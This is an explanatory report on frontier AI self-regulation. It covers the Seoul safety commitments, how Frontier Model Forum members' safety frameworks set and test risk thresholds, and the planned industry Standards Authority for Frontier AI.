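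In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. The plan suggests that three of the Forum's founders saw a need for something firmer than its voluntary briefs.

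Bill Gates said that month that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, who had welcomed the Forum on Meta's behalf in 2024 and has since left the company, argued that AI labs could not keep assessing their own work, according to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026). The Forum's defence is that it prepared early. Meserole told Congress that its members had built the sharing channel, funded research and developed ways of managing risk before models reached their present abilities. No law had required this, and a government starting from nothing would have taken longer.

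That defence does not address a complaint from Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies settling "who writes them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). As a competitor, Gomez has interests of his own. But the Forum had once planned an advisory board with people from outside the industry, which would have partly answered his objection.

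## The Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. All six members of the Forum signed, including Amazon and Meta, which had joined the Forum the day before. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the other ten as Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. More companies had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

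The companies made the pledge themselves. The Forum did not sign it, but Meserole welcomed it and looked forward to working with others to "turn the commitments into practice".

### What the companies promised

The full text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight commitments grouped under three outcomes:

- Companies manage the risks of their models. They assess a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose them, and describe in advance what they will do if a model reaches one.
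- Companies are accountable for keeping to this. They assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
- Companies are open about it. They report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, and explain how outsiders take part in checking them, "if at all".

One example of a threshold, from the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), is the ability to give clear instructions for making a deadly and contagious pathogen. Once a model can do this, its developer needs safeguards that bring the risk down to a tolerable level. If no safeguards are good enough, the company promises not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is the strongest promise in the pledge.

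The company itself chooses the threshold, tests the model, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It should take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but does not need anyone's approval. It can also change its approach if it publishes the change and the reasons, so it could raise a threshold it found inconvenient without breaking the pledge.

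The commitments were voluntary, with no penalties and no inspector. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, expected the frameworks to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

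Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted an exception to the promise of openness. Companies can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share it with trusted bodies such as governments.

Four leading developers had made an earlier promise around the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", called them a historic first, and pointed to the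 planned network of government safety institutes. The spokesperson did not mention mandatory rules or the developers' failure to provide access.

### Who published a framework, and when

The companies had to publish by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, and all six Forum members met the deadline. Three already had a framework when they signed. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in late 2023, and Google followed in May 2024, a few days before Seoul. Meta announced its framework on 3 February 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon followed within about a week.

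| Member | Framework | First published | One of its cyber thresholds in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Late 2023 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
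| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Breaks into a well-protected company network without human help |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Gives attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Gives moderately skilled attackers material help in finding and exploiting new, high-value flaws |

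The thresholds in the table come from the February 2026 report on cyber risks in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* series. All six frameworks were still in place then, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had revised theirs by mid-2025.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories: the Forum's six members and four of the ten others (Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI). The list does not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

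By that count, every Forum member kept the promise to publish, compared with four of the ten other signatories. This is weak evidence that membership caused the difference. Half of the members had a framework before Seoul, and the Forum's current criteria require members to publish guidelines on risk anyway.

For large developers, publishing a framework is no longer purely voluntary. A Californian law, SB 53, has required it since January 2026.

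### Do the frameworks contain what the companies pledged?

When METR first compared AI companies' safety frameworks in August 2024, each one used capability thresholds and included a commitment to test whether models were approaching them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), whose contributors came from universities, think tanks and standards bodies, compared the frameworks with international standards for risk management. It found that they contain concrete mechanisms, such as set triggers for evaluations, but that only some include outside assessments or channels for reporting incidents. Both works compare documents, so they can't show whether a company follows its own rules.

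The frameworks are weaker on the Seoul text's standard that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Meta's cyber threshold comes close, because testers can build a fully patched network that requires multi-factor authentication and see whether the model breaks in by itself. Google's is much harder to test, because it depends on an estimate of expected harm and on what counts as "severe". Several others depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that developers have to use their own judgement about these words, and that this makes it harder to compare companies.

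The choice of baseline could matter even more. A developer can measure the danger of a new model against a fixed point in the past, or against whatever is available now. The June 2025 report on thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series shows that members did this differently:

- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account.
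- Microsoft looked at what a model added to currently available tools, including open-weight models.
- Amazon made a similar comparison with public research and existing tools.
- Meta asked whether a model made possible any harmful outcome that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, did not.

Suppose a careless company releases a model that helps novices make a pathogen, and a second company then finishes an equally capable model. The second model is dangerous when compared with what was available in 2023, but it adds almost nothing to what is available after the first release, so it might pass an assessment of marginal risk. The Forum had not specified a baseline in its July 2024 advice on marginal risk, but it now warned of "risk creep", a gradual build-up of risk from many small increases.

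Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if competitors went ahead without similar ones. OpenAI set the strictest conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and still protect its model better than the competitor did. Anthropic promised to stay more cautious than the competitor and to press for regulation. Google wrote more generally that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

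A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous ability is already widely available, one company's restraint protects few people, and the most careful developers fall behind. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, but it lets companies define their thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", so they can probably claim to have kept to the letter of the pledge. Still, someone reading the promise not to deploy would be unlikely to realize that it might depend on what a competitor does.

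### The Forum's guidance on frameworks

In its August 2024 update, the Forum asked what a coherent safety framework should contain. It answered in November, three months before the deadline, with a brief titled *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The brief lists five components: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against those thresholds, reducing the risks, and governance. The Forum matched each component to parts of the Seoul text and called the list a "preliminary consensus" among its members.

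The Forum's advice was a useful checklist for companies writing their first framework, but it softened the strongest promise. In Seoul, the companies had agreed that in the extreme case they would neither develop nor deploy a model. The Forum advised them to commit to "pause development or deployment to the public". A company could follow that advice and still train a dangerous model or use it internally, as long as it didn't release the model to the public. Someone could still steal the model, and it could still cause harm inside the company.

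The thresholds brief came out on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit and too late to affect most of the members' first frameworks. It compares four ways of setting thresholds. Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because small models can also be dangerous. A limit on risk itself, such as the accepted chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour in aviation, would be the most direct, but AI developers lack the accident data to calculate it. Most frameworks use capabilities as a compromise. For the fourth type, thresholds based on harmful outcomes, the Forum took its example from the framework that Meta, a member, had announced four days earlier.

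The technical reports that followed in 2025 are more detailed. In April, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* described three common ways to test whether a model has reached a threshold. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare it with an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it probably poses no greater biological risk. If it doesn't, the developer can test for a particular skill that would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. If the model can supply that skill, the developer can simulate much of an attack by having novices attempt the main steps with and without the model's help. The Forum presented this order as a guide and expected developers to vary it.

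The June report on mitigations, also in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* series, describes how developers can reduce the danger. They can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict who has access, or help outsiders defend themselves. The Forum acknowledged that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse, and that people may be able to restore knowledge a developer has tried to remove.

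These limits are most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. The Forum noted only that developers of such models "may have different practices". Meta's framework deals with the problem more directly by including the planned type of release (closed, limited or open) in a model's risk rating.

In August 2025 the Forum covered third-party assessments in another part of its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* series. Outsiders can check a developer's own tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum thought this could complement internal safety work but not replace it. It described what members did or were considering, "rather than prescribed standards", and noted that few organisations could do such assessments well. Its caution is understandable in a young field, but it left each company free to decide whether and when to invite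 outsiders and how much to show them.

The Forum's influence on its members' frameworks is hard to identify. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks after the November brief and included the features it recommends. But the Forum had taken those features from the Seoul text and from frameworks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published. METR had also described the common elements in August 2024, so the three companies could have learned of them from any of these sources.

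Members have agreed on some of the substance. By June 2025 every member's framework covered at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously. By February 2026 most had also settled on two main cyber dangers: a model that makes unskilled attackers much more effective, and a model that can carry out a whole attack alone. The Frontier Model Forum probably helped, since it brought members' experts together to compare their thresholds. Still, in April 2025 the Forum found "significant variation" in how companies implemented their frameworks, and the different baselines and vague cyber thresholds show that much of it remained.

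The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page describes a goal that includes "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements". The reports are less ambitious. They give developers a shared vocabulary and a good account of the options, and leave the choice to each company.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), Hassabis wanted an American-led body that would vet the most powerful models before release and slow the industry down if necessary.

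Both are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. FINRA can fine its members or bar them from the business, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the AI companies plan to go ahead without government oversight. Stan noted that they had not yet set out any enforcement powers. Without government oversight or enforcement powers, the new authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective.

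Even so, it would go further than the Forum's advice and voluntary warnings by setting standards for testing and incident reporting and certifying outside auditors. Certification could help address the lack of common technical standards for assessors, a problem the Forum identified in 2025. The White House and some leading AI companies have also released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

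Gates and Clegg's doubts about self-regulation apply to the authority, as does Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. The Straits Times reported that Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing requires expensive computing power and highly paid specialists. That is probably realistic, but it would leave the authority dependent on the companies it is meant to judge. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that whether a FINRA-style regulator succeeded would depend on early choices about its design.

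The Forum's own members disagree about the idea. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against it. The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known people to run it. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched it.
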